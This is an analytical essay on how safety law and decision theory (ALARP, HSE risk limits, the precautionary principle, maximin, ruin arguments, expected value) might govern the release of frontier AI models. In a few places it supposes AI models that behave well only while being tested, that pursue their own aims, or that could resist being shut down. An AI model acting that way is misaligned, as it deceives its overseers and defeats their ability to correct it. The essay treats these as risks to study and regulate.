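One objection to reasonableness is that the provider who judges what is reasonable also profits from the sale. A court may have no chance to correct a self-serving judgment after an irreversible harm. Another objection is that providers know what a safeguard costs much more precisely than what it prevents, so they may give the cost too much weight. Harms to privacy or equal treatment are especially hard to price.

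These are good reasons not to leave the judgment to the provider alone, but weaker reasons to ignore cost. AFAP also gives providers discretion, because their engineers decide what is possible or feasible. ALARP lets providers consider cost but requires them to prove that it is grossly disproportionate, which answers part of the objection. That burden of proof makes vague estimates of the harm less useful to them.

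Article 9 has a limited role in decisions about frontier models. It covers AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, while general-purpose models have separate rules. It was due to apply to those uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 9(3) also limits the duty to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. By contrast, HSE considers banning an activity when it poses a severe risk that nobody can reduce.

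### Stretching the limits to the whole world

HSE's limits on individual risk give strange results for a harm that would kill everyone. If an activity had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing human extinction, each person's risk would be no higher than HSE's limit for the public. With 8 billion people alive, expected deaths would be 800,000 a year. Even at one in a million, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable for an individual, expected deaths would be 8,000 a year.

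The limit for industrial disasters takes account of how many people die together. One way to extend it to other numbers of deaths, *N*, is to lower the permitted frequency in inverse proportion:

yearly limit = (1 in 5,000) × (50 ÷ *N*)

For 500 deaths, the limit is 1 in 50,000. For 8 billion, it is about 1.25 in a trillion, which is 80 million times stricter than the individual limit for the public. At the limit, the expected number of deaths is one per century, whatever the size of the accident. The withdrawn guidance on major accidents used this inverse scaling for industrial sites. Some analysts would lower the limit even faster as deaths increase, because they consider one large disaster worse than many small ones that kill the same number in total. HSE noted that researchers had questioned this extra weighting.

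A limit of 1.25 in a trillion is not an official standard. HSE confines the 50-death criterion to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Human extinction would involve 160 million times as many deaths as the accident for which HSE set the limit. Ministers were also judging a risk to people living near one group of installations, so their decision is weak evidence of what the whole world should tolerate for benefits it might share.

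The calculation does show how strict a limit becomes when it accounts for the number of deaths. In their particle collider example, Ord and colleagues supposed that people would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiments. HSE's scaled limit allows one death per century, so reaching that total would take 100,000 years.

No one could show that an activity met the scaled limit, either. In the earlier example of a safety report with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the possible flaw alone added a risk of about one in a million, which is 800,000 times the limit. A regulator who enforced the limit would have to forbid every activity with a credible route to extinction. The regulator's decisions would then depend almost entirely on which routes count as credible, which is close to HSE's first condition for invoking precaution.

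### Whether any cost is disproportionate to extinction

Some people regard extinction as infinitely bad. If it is, multiplying its severity by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so a one in a billion chance of extinction looks no better than a one in ten chance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing about safety cases for AI, suggest that ALARP eases this problem.

ALARP helps developers choose between safeguards. A developer can look for further measures and prefer those that most reduce the probability of extinction for a given cost, without putting a value on human survival. If two tests cost the same and one is more likely to detect a misaligned model, the developer should choose that one, however bad extinction would be.

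It is harder to see how the developer could use ALARP to decide when to stop adding safeguards. Under ALARP, the developer may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If the loss is infinite, any safeguard that lowers its probability has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. ALARP then requires the same as a strict reading of AFAP.

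Assuming a very large but finite loss avoids this result. Valuing 8 billion lives at £2 million each gives a loss of £16 quadrillion, ignoring any value placed on future generations.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Benefit | Most the developer must spend, with a factor of ten |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in a million | £16 billion | £160 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £16 million | £160 million |
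| 1 in a trillion | £16,000 | £160,000 |

Gross disproportion is now possible in principle. A developer could refuse a £1 billion safeguard if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion, but not if the reduction were one in a million. To justify refusing, the developer would have to know which figure was right, and no test or argument about a frontier model is nearly that precise. Because the burden of proof lies with the developer, it would have to adopt the safeguard.

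A developer could still refuse a measure that has no effect on the danger. For example, a filter that blocks swear words does nothing to stop a model from pursuing its own aims. This defence works even if extinction is infinitely bad, because a safeguard that leaves the probability of extinction unchanged has no benefit. But the developer would need a convincing reason to think the effect was zero, and a lack of evidence that the safeguard works would not be enough.

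The most effective safeguard is not to release the model, which would remove nearly all the risk that comes from release. If the loss from extinction is infinite, no amount of lost profit could be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so ALARP would forbid any release with a chance of causing extinction. British regulators have avoided this kind of conclusion by leaving others to decide whether an activity should go ahead at all. When HSE considered the risks of nuclear power stations, it looked only at what safeguards they should have, and left Parliament to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justified the risks.

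British practice also excludes some considerations that would matter for an AI release, because a company counts only the risks and sacrifices within its own undertaking. In HSE's example, a railway operator that raises its fares need not consider whether some passengers will switch to driving and die on the roads, although the government may. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not justify skipping a safeguard by pointing to patients who would miss a cure, or to a competitor that would release a more dangerous model first. Both could be important reasons for a government to allow a release, but it would have to weigh them by some test other than the company's ALARP duty.

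Feakins, Habli and Morgan are therefore right that a developer can use ALARP without measuring how bad extinction would be, as long as the developer is only choosing which safeguard to add next. HSE uses an upper limit on risk to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, but it has no such limit for extinction.

### When there is no good practice to follow

In most cases, British inspectors can skip this arithmetic and compare a company's safeguards with *good practice*, the controls that HSE recognises as satisfying the law. HSE decides which controls qualify in discussions with employers, trade unions, suppliers and other experts. It assumes that good practice already strikes the right balance between cost and risk, so a factory owner who fits the usual guard to a machine does not have to weigh the guard's cost against the injuries it would prevent.

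New technologies may have no established good practice. HSE then expects companies to follow whatever existing practice applies, look for anything more they could do, and work out from first principles how the remaining risk compares with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. ONR likewise treats good practice as only a starting point in novel cases. It expects companies to begin with the safest option and to record why they rejected the alternatives.

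An AI developer could borrow some practices from older industries. Banks and armed forces have long experience protecting secrets, which would help a developer prevent theft of its model's weights. A developer can also release a new model to a small group of users first, as drug companies do in trials. But no older industry has an established way to verify the aims of a product that may behave well only while someone is testing it.

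Copying other AI developers would not solve the problem. HSE tells its staff that a strict standard is not compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it, since somebody has to evaluate it first. A lax standard can also be inadequate even if everyone shares it, which is why a court held the owners of the tugboat without a radio liable. No regulator has recognised good practice for aligning frontier models, as HSE does for workplace safety, and the people who know most about the available safeguards mostly work for the companies that would have to pay for them.

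Good practice also takes time to develop, and much of it comes from accidents such as the Buncefield explosion. If the first serious failure of a model could be irreversible, regulators would have to learn from smaller failures and near misses, which may not resemble a serious one.

When good practice is missing, ALARP depends more on comparing risk with sacrifice, and people have the least evidence for that comparison when a technology is new. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE told inspectors that in such cases, if the uncertainty was large, companies should implement any measure that seemed reasonable at first sight. An AI developer could apply that rule easily enough to an extra month of testing or a limit on who may use the model. The rule is much less helpful for a measure such as a five-year delay, because people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether the delay seems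 reasonable.

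## The precautionary principle

Under ALARP, people compare a risk with the cost of reducing it, which is hard when scientists have not confirmed that the danger exists. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for that situation. Its supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while the link to lung disease was unproven, and the proof came too late to prevent much of the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* identifies dissatisfaction with decisions like this one as a main reason people want such a principle.

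### Three official versions

Governments agreed on a fairly modest version of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against them. Governments still decide which measures are worth their cost. They also have to apply the principle only "according to their capabilities", so a poor country may do less than a rich one.

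A stronger version came from 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists who met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The harm doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, and the measures don't have to be cost-effective. The statement also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and requires an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including not going ahead.

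A sensible reading of this burden is that a company must meet some fixed standard of proof, whereas previously its opponents had to meet one. Critics have taken it to mean that the company must prove its product safe beyond all doubt, which nobody can do. As with negligence and ALARP, who bears the burden can decide the outcome when the evidence is unclear. The burden also affects how much people learn about a product's dangers, because a maker who can sell the product until someone proves it dangerous has a reason not to look for them.

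The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, took a middle position in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It wanted to guide regulators and to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to protect their own industries. Under the Communication, regulators may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. They then make what the Commission calls a political decision about how much risk society should accept. They might ban the product, pay for research, warn the public or do nothing.

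Any precautionary measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. It must also treat similar cases alike, be consistent with earlier measures, and rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, with public health given more weight than money. Measures are provisional and remain in place until scientists learn enough, rather than until a fixed date. Reviewing decisions as evidence improves works better for bans than for permissions, since a permission may lead to irreversible harm before it is reviewed.

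The Commission did not accept Wingspread's general rule about the burden of proof. European companies already have to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe to get approval to sell them. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that for most other products, consumers have to show the danger, although regulators may shift the burden to the producer in particular cases.

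### Harm, evidence and response

Every version has three parts: a harm that triggers it, a standard of evidence, and a response.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not let uncertainty delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are partly unproven | Take precautions, and make the proponent bear the burden of proof |
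| European Commission | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | A scientific evaluation that finds a possible danger but can't determine the risk | Take a proportionate, provisional measure, from research to a ban |

HSE's conditions for precaution fit the same pattern, in which a small change to one part can change the result completely. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, compares two rules for irreversible harm. The first bans any activity that might cause it, which would stop almost everything. The second requires some scientific evidence before a regulator replaces the activity with a feasible alternative, so a dangerous activity would continue if nobody had a substitute.

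The economist Alan Randall proposes that a worse threat or stronger evidence should justify a stronger remedy. He would also accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to help people learn more about the threat. A temporary limit on a new pesticide while biologists study its effects would therefore need less evidence than a permanent ban. The reason is much the same as for option value, which favours waiting only when people can learn something.

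The evidence does not have to include a probability. In a dispute about growth hormones in beef, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held that governments may base food safety measures on a risk assessment without numbers. But people still have to decide whether they would rather risk false alarms or missed effects. Scientists usually try to avoid announcing an effect that doesn't exist, even if this means missing some real ones for a while. A regulator who misses a real effect may let people die, so some philosophers think regulators should tolerate more false alarms than scientists do. Toxicologists already apply this preference when they use a safety factor, usually 100, with animal data.

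One objection is that people who always give frightening evidence extra weight will end up with a distorted picture of the world. This objection applies less to toxicologists who use a safety factor of 100, because they can act as though humans might be 100 times more sensitive than rats until they know more, without believing that humans are.

### When the worst case should decide

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because it needs no probabilities, it is an obvious way to make precaution precise, but it is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first because its worst outcome is better by 1, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

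The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defends maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls's work on justice. Gardiner (2004) outlined the argument for climate change, and he developed it in a 2006 paper. It has four premises:

1. The decision-makers do not know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have good reason to doubt the figures they have.
2. They care relatively little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
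3. The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

If all four premises are true, Gardiner concludes, decision-makers should choose the option with the best worst outcome. The first premise excludes cases like the 99 percent chance above, where an ordinary calculation would do better. The second means that they give up little they value by being cautious, and the third means that they could lose a great deal by going ahead. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, or choosing it would not protect them. The fourth premise keeps them from giving up something useful to avoid an unrealistic threat.

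Gardiner argues that climate change satisfies these conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Economists had estimated the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2 percent of world production. To show how little that is, Gardiner quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

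For AI, the second premise is the hardest to defend. Someone who expects a new model to help cure cancer cares a lot about the gains from releasing it. A defender of maximin could answer that no cure makes up for extinction. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the premise roughly this way, as the claim that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. The guaranteed minimum is also in doubt, because a developer that holds back its model can't guarantee that a competitor will do the same.

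Steel mainly objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is nearly free and is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, almost any sensible rule recommends it, so the example gives no special support to maximin and doesn't show what to do when a precaution is expensive or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single rule.

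A case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how two cautious rules can lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink from the lake. The case counts this harm as a loss of 5 and the death of the lake as a loss of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would work.

| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
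|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the lake is treated. *Minimax regret*, another cautious rule, compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could fall short by 7, if the treatment would have worked, while adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5, so this rule recommends treating the lake. Gardiner's conditions help to avoid such conflicts, because a precaution that sacrifices little and works reliably does well under both rules.

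In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that precaution is better justified by giving worse outcomes extra weight than by appealing to unknown probabilities. People can give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities precisely. On this view, learning that a catastrophe had exactly a 1 percent chance would not by itself remove the case for precaution.

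### Whether the principle forbids every option

A strong version of the principle, which prohibits anything that might cause serious harm, can prohibit both an action and a ban on that action. If an insecticide might seriously harm wildlife, the government must ban it. But a ban might let mosquitoes return and spread malaria, so the same rule prohibits the ban. Sunstein makes this objection in *Precautions & nature*, where he calls the strongest forms of the principle incoherent. He thinks people overlook the problem because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

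The history of asbestos suggests that the weak versions of the precautionary principle matter in practice. Critics often call them trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But even if nobody defends that demand in theory, regulators can act on it by waiting for one more study each year.

Steel considers several replies to Sunstein and finds most of them inadequate. One is to ignore any danger without enough evidence behind it. This removes fanciful dangers, but if there is good evidence both that the insecticide harms wildlife and that a ban would spread malaria, the precautionary principle still forbids both using the insecticide and banning it. Another reply is to apply the principle only to the danger under discussion. A surgeon who gives antibiotics to prevent an infection would then be taking a precaution, even if the drugs encourage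 resistant bacteria. Steel objects that nothing justifies leaving a serious side effect out of the decision.

A third reply is that governments have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to prevent it. This distinction would count against many of the regulations that supporters of precaution want, because imposing a regulation is also an act. If a government bans an insecticide and the ban causes malaria deaths, it has arguably done harm, whereas if it leaves the insecticide on sale, it only fails to prevent harm by others.

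Steel's own version starts from the idea in the Rio Declaration that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. He treats this as a restriction on how people decide. It rules out any procedure that would leave the limit on arsenic in drinking water unset until scientists stopped disagreeing, but it doesn't determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. The government then specifies the harm, the evidence and the response to suit the case, subject to two requirements. *Consistency* means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

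A government would first choose a safety target, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that produces a consistent rule. In the insecticide case, a rule against any possible harm is inconsistent, because a ban might do harm too. The government could instead require scientific evidence of serious harm. If there is such evidence against the insecticide and against an outright ban, but none against replacing the insecticide with bed nets and a safer chemical, the rule supports the replacement without also counting against it. If two replacements would both meet the target, the government should choose the cheaper one.

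This answers Sunstein's objection as long as at least one option carries no well-supported risk of the same kind of catastrophe. If every option carries such a risk, no version of the principle passes the consistency test, and people need another way to decide. Steel accepts that the principle cannot justify everything done in the name of caution. For example, if no version consistently recommended invading Iraq in 2003, the principle could not justify the invasion, however serious the threat seemed.

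The choice of target also matters for AI. Delaying a powerful model might lead to the deaths of patients it would have helped. If the target is to avoid any large loss of life, the same rule may forbid both release and delay. If the target is to avoid human extinction, those deaths, terrible as they are, do not count against a delay unless it also makes extinction more likely. A rule can therefore pass the consistency test partly because of which harms its authors chose to include in the target, and they should have to defend that choice.

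### Ruin and genetically modified crops

The former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues argued in 2014 that the principle should apply only to *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They would leave harms that stay local to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their argument depends on the risk being taken repeatedly. A gambler who bets everything on each round may win many times, but a single loss wipes out the earlier winnings and ends the game.

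If an activity has the same chance *p* of causing ruin every year, the chance of ruin within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, this chance is about 1 percent after a century, 10 percent after a thousand years and 63 percent after ten thousand. Read's *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* therefore describes ruin as a statistical certainty if people continue the activity. It adds that damage can rise suddenly with scale. Jumping off a footstool is very unlikely to kill someone, but jumping off a twenty-storey building will.

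The argument that a repeated small risk of ruin eventually makes ruin certain is mathematically correct, but only if the risk stays above some minimum level. If an activity has a 1 percent chance of causing ruin in its first decade and people halve the risk every decade after that, the total chance never exceeds about 2 percent. The argument is therefore strongest against risks that people would run indefinitely without learning how to reduce them. It also applies to inaction, because a civilisation that gives up a technology for deflecting asteroids runs a small risk of ruin every year.

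Taleb and his colleagues applied their argument to genetically modified crops. Farmers plant the same few varieties over huge areas, and pollen and seeds cross borders, so a hidden flaw could appear in many places at once. Engineers can also move genes between species that would never interbreed, which skips the slow process in which failed combinations die out locally. Taleb and his colleagues thought the principle was less suited to nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is more limited and better understood.

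Critics reply that conventional breeders also create new combinations of genes, and that farmers were planting single varieties over large areas long before genetic engineering. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from genetically engineered crops was less safe than other food, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems.

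A supporter of the ruin argument can answer that a good record is weak evidence against rare disasters. By the rule of three, thirty years without a global catastrophe puts the yearly chance below only about 10 percent. But the same limit applies to every thirty-year-old technology, including harmless ones. The record alone is therefore no reason to single out genetically modified crops, and the case against them depends on whether a flaw could plausibly spread through the world's food supply faster than farmers could switch to other seeds. Taleb and his colleagues describe how a flaw could spread, but they have much less evidence that nobody could contain it.

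Refusing genetically modified crops can also do harm. Scientists engineered golden rice to supply vitamin A, because a lack of it blinds and kills children in poor countries. Someone who accepts the ruin argument can reply that these losses are terrible but not ruin, and that governments could supply the vitamin in other ways. The strength of that reply depends on how well the alternatives work for these children.

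None of the three official versions of the precautionary principle requires a ban whenever harmlessness can't be proved. Gardiner quotes, as an example of hostile criticism, a former American trade official who described the European approach to genetically modified crops as "if we can't prove absolutely that it is harmless, let's ban it". Under WTO rules on food safety, a country may take provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, provided that it looks for more evidence and reviews the measures within a reasonable time. In 2006, a WTO panel ruled against the EU over its delays in approving genetically modified crops and against several member states that had banned them. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. It held that the bans did not qualify as provisional measures because there was already enough evidence to assess the risk.

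### Keeping out imaginary disasters

Anyone can invent a story in which a new product destroys the world. If such a story were enough to trigger precaution, people could block any product, and they could block any precaution by inventing a similar story about the precaution itself. Most defenders of the principle therefore require the danger to be plausible, as Gardiner does in his fourth premise.

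The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility the way scientists judge a new hypothesis, by asking whether it fits with what they already know, whether it explains anything, and whether something similar has happened before. A claim that a new virus could cause a pandemic passes easily because other viruses have caused one. The European Commission also says regulators should consider the views of a minority of scientists, if those scientists are credible and reputable. This matters for new dangers because the first people to notice one are usually in the minority.

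Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability. Someone may understand exactly how a disaster could happen and still think it almost impossible. The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the air, for example, rested on a plausible mechanism. That was a good reason to do the calculation that dispelled the fear, though it would have been a weak reason to ignore the result.

A plausibility test works well for deciding what to investigate, but less well for deciding what to ban. If people can't investigate further, they have to judge whether a danger is credible enough to act on, which is a rough judgment of probability. This weakens the claim that precaution can do without any probabilities. However, that judgment needs much less precision than an expected-value calculation, because people only have to agree that the danger is credible enough.

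### Whether the principle contradicts itself

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle is inconsistent with other reasonable rules of choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) extends both of his main results.

Peterson's first result concerns a precautionary rule with two parts. If one option is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, people should choose the other, and if both are equally likely to cause one, neither is better. When some catastrophes are worse than others, this rule conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose each of two options has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The first has a 9 percent chance of killing a million people and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The second has these chances reversed. Under the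 rule, neither option is better, although the first obviously is.

This is a good objection, but a supporter of precaution can repair the rule by dropping its second part. When two options are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, people can then compare how bad the catastrophes would be. Stewart acknowledges that supporters may want to do this.

Peterson's second result concerns a weaker rule that is harder to give up. When two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes and neither chance is negligible, the rule is to reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the other to cause the catastrophe. Peterson shows that the rule conflicts with the idea that a better chance of a good outcome can sometimes make up for a higher chance of a catastrophe.

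Consider two development programmes, each of which could end in catastrophe, bring a small improvement or abolish poverty.

| | Catastrophe | Small improvement | End of poverty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First programme | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Second programme | 3% | 1% | 96% |

If 3 percent counts as sufficiently more than 1 percent, the rule forbids the second programme. Anyone who thinks the second programme is acceptable has to give up the rule or make an exception to it.

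Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, objected that Peterson had assumed too much, because people who appeal to precaution often can't say which outcomes are more likely and may think that catastrophes and ordinary benefits have no common measure. Steel similarly doubted that anyone could say, without being arbitrary, exactly how much extra benefit balances a given increase in the chance of catastrophe. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that Boyer had not questioned the logic of the proof.

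Stewart shows that the conflict remains without most of these assumptions. People only need to be able to pick out the acceptable options from a list, without ranking every outcome or comparing every probability. No benefit has to balance a risk exactly. The contradiction follows if there is even one pair of options, like the two programmes, in which the riskier one is acceptable.

The second result now rests on so few assumptions that it is almost a plain contradiction between "never" and "at least once". Boyer is right that someone who sincerely believes "never" can reject the second programme and every other trade of this kind without contradicting themselves. But the proof shows that they must then refuse any benefit, however large, once the added chance of catastrophe passes the threshold. Many people who support precaution in environmental policy would probably not go that far.

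Stewart suggests keeping part of each idea by applying them in turn. People start with the range of probabilities that the evidence allows. They discard any option that does not have the highest expected value at some point in that range. From the remaining options, they choose the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

The earlier choice between acting now and waiting for a perfect test shows how this works. Acting gains 10 if the action is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe, while waiting reduces the gain to 8 but avoids the loss. Suppose the chance of an unsafe outcome is somewhere between 0.1 and 20 percent.

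| Choice | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Act now | 9.89 | −12 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 7.99 | 6.4 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

The first step removes never acting, because it is not the best choice anywhere in the range. The second step selects waiting over acting now, because 6.4 is better than −12. Maximin alone would rank waiting and never acting equally, since the worst outcome of each is 0. If no test were available, the choice would be between acting now and never acting. Each would be best somewhere in the range, so both would pass the first step, and the second step would select never acting.

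The philosopher Paul Bartha and several co-authors, including Steel, prefer the opposite order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. They would also wait in this example. The two approaches differ if the evidence narrows the range to between 0.1 and 1 percent. Acting now then has the highest expected value throughout the range, so people following Stewart's rule would act. Under the other approach, people would still wait if a loss of 100 counts as a catastrophe. Stewart's rule seems better for losses that people could survive, but for extinction it makes the decision depend heavily on the upper end of the range, the figure people are least able to agree on.

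### One release or all of them

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent it. They describe four "survival stories". AI might reach a technical limit before it becomes powerful enough, or people might ban dangerous research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that leave humanity alone, or people might be able to control them with near-perfect safety measures. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6 percent.

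Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes this approach, which makes optimists explain what they expect to save humanity, but thinks it leaves out some dangers. The four stories fit a sudden disaster better than a gradual one. If governments, armies and banks come to depend on connected AI systems, each may become a little more fragile until an ordinary shock brings many down together. A technical limit on AI would not prevent this, because existing systems could do the damage. Vredenburgh compares it with a financial crisis, in which banks gradually reduce their reserves and cover each other's shortfalls, so that nothing seems wrong until they are all exposed.

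Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also think a serious accident is more likely to lead to a ban than careful reflection is. Vredenburgh agrees, at least for sudden disasters, and gives another reason. A politician who reflected carefully might turn to the precautionary principle, but it does not settle whether to judge each release separately or all of them together, a point Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma.

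Suppose a regulator applies precaution to any decision with more than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and each new model adds a 0.1 percent chance. If the regulator assesses each release separately, none reaches the threshold and the regulator never intervenes, even though the total chance after 50 releases is about 4.9 percent. A regulator who considered the whole series would have stopped it. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take this longer view, given how they have dealt with climate change.

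Vredenburgh adds that for a single release, the principle would probably require developers to go ahead, because the risk is small and the benefits are significant. The official versions do not go that far. When a danger does not trigger the Rio, Wingspread or European rule, that rule gives no guidance, and people have to decide on other grounds. Also, not every release is a small step. Releasing the first model that could resist being shut down might pass the threshold by itself.

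A regulator could deal with part of the problem by setting a risk limit for the whole series and giving each release a share of it. With a limit of 1 percent, ten models at 0.1 percent each would use it up. This would stop developers from avoiding the rule by releasing many slightly better models instead of one much better one. But someone would still have to decide whether the series covers one company or the whole world, and one year or a century, and nobody can measure the risk of a single model to within 0.1 percent.

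If reflection fails, people can only hope for an accident that frightens them into a ban. Vredenburgh objects morally to pursuing this as a strategy, because a regulator who kept safety rules weak to let an accident happen would be using its victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. Keeping the rules weak only to help the economy would not use anyone in this way, but the regulator would then have no particular reason to expect a useful accident, one bad enough to change people's minds but small enough for them to survive.

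## Expected value when the worst outcome is extreme

A precautionary rule can stop a release without anyone estimating its benefits. Deciding by expected value requires that estimate, because every possible outcome, good or bad, counts in proportion to its probability.

### Why people defend the rule

Suppose a health service with 1,000 dying patients can afford one of two programmes. The first will save 100 of them. The second has a 60 percent chance of saving 200 and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected number of survivors is 120. If the service makes hundreds of choices like this, it will almost certainly save more people by always choosing the programme with the higher expected number of survivors. Even in a single choice, patients who don't know which of them would be saved have a 12 percent chance of surviving under the second programme and 10 percent under the first.

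The argument from repeated choices fails for a decision that could end all later ones, but another argument does not need repetition. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as though maximising the expected value of some scale, called *utility*. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad has to reject this second condition.

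The proof lets people choose their own utility scale. For example, a second million pounds can add less utility than the first. But the proof doesn't determine where extinction belongs on that scale, and this causes most of the difficulties with extreme outcomes.

### The break-even probability

Let *B* be how much better a successful release is than no release, and *L* how much worse a disaster is than a successful release. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected value of releasing, compared with not releasing, is:

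(1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × (*B* − *L*) = *B* − *pL*

This is zero when *p* = *B* ÷ *L*, so the *break-even probability* is the benefit divided by the loss. In the earlier example, an action gained 10 if it was safe and lost 100 if it was not. The benefit is 10 and the loss, measured from success to disaster, is 110, so the break-even probability is about 9 percent. When the loss is thousands of times larger than the benefit, it makes little difference whether the loss is measured from success or from the present state.

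The formula is useful when nobody knows *p* exactly, because people only need to know whether it is above or below the break-even point. If extinction would be a loss of £16 quadrillion, as in the ALARP example, a release worth £16 billion breaks even at a risk of one in a million, and a release worth £1.6 trillion breaks even at one in 10,000. Someone who thinks the risk is at least 1 percent would reject both releases without having to decide whether it is 1 percent or 10 percent.

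Some people state a break-even probability directly instead of calculating one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it a "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent for AI development as a whole, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name a figure but thinks the acceptable risk is far below the present risk.

### Why eight billion lives have no simple price

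Safety agencies put a money value, called the *value of a statistical life*, on preventing a death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American agencies use about $10 million. Like HSE's benchmark, the figure reflects what people will pay for small changes in their own risk, about $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

Multiplying $10 million by 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output. But someone who pays $100 to avoid a tiny risk can't pay $5 million to avoid a 50 percent risk, and probably wouldn't accept $5 million to face one. Even at 1 percent, the same rate implies that an average American would pay $100,000 to remove the risk, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. People could conceivably pay that much only by spreading the payment over many years.

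The figure also comes from people thinking about their own deaths in a world where their children and countries survive them. Extinction would destroy both, so adding up individual values may leave out much of what people would lose. People in poor countries pay less for safety because they have less money, which is no reason to think their deaths matter less.

The value of a statistical life is more reliable as a guide to spending on small reductions in risk, which is how Jones uses it. He assumes a single extinction risk at the end of about a decade and gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending then satisfies:

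share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

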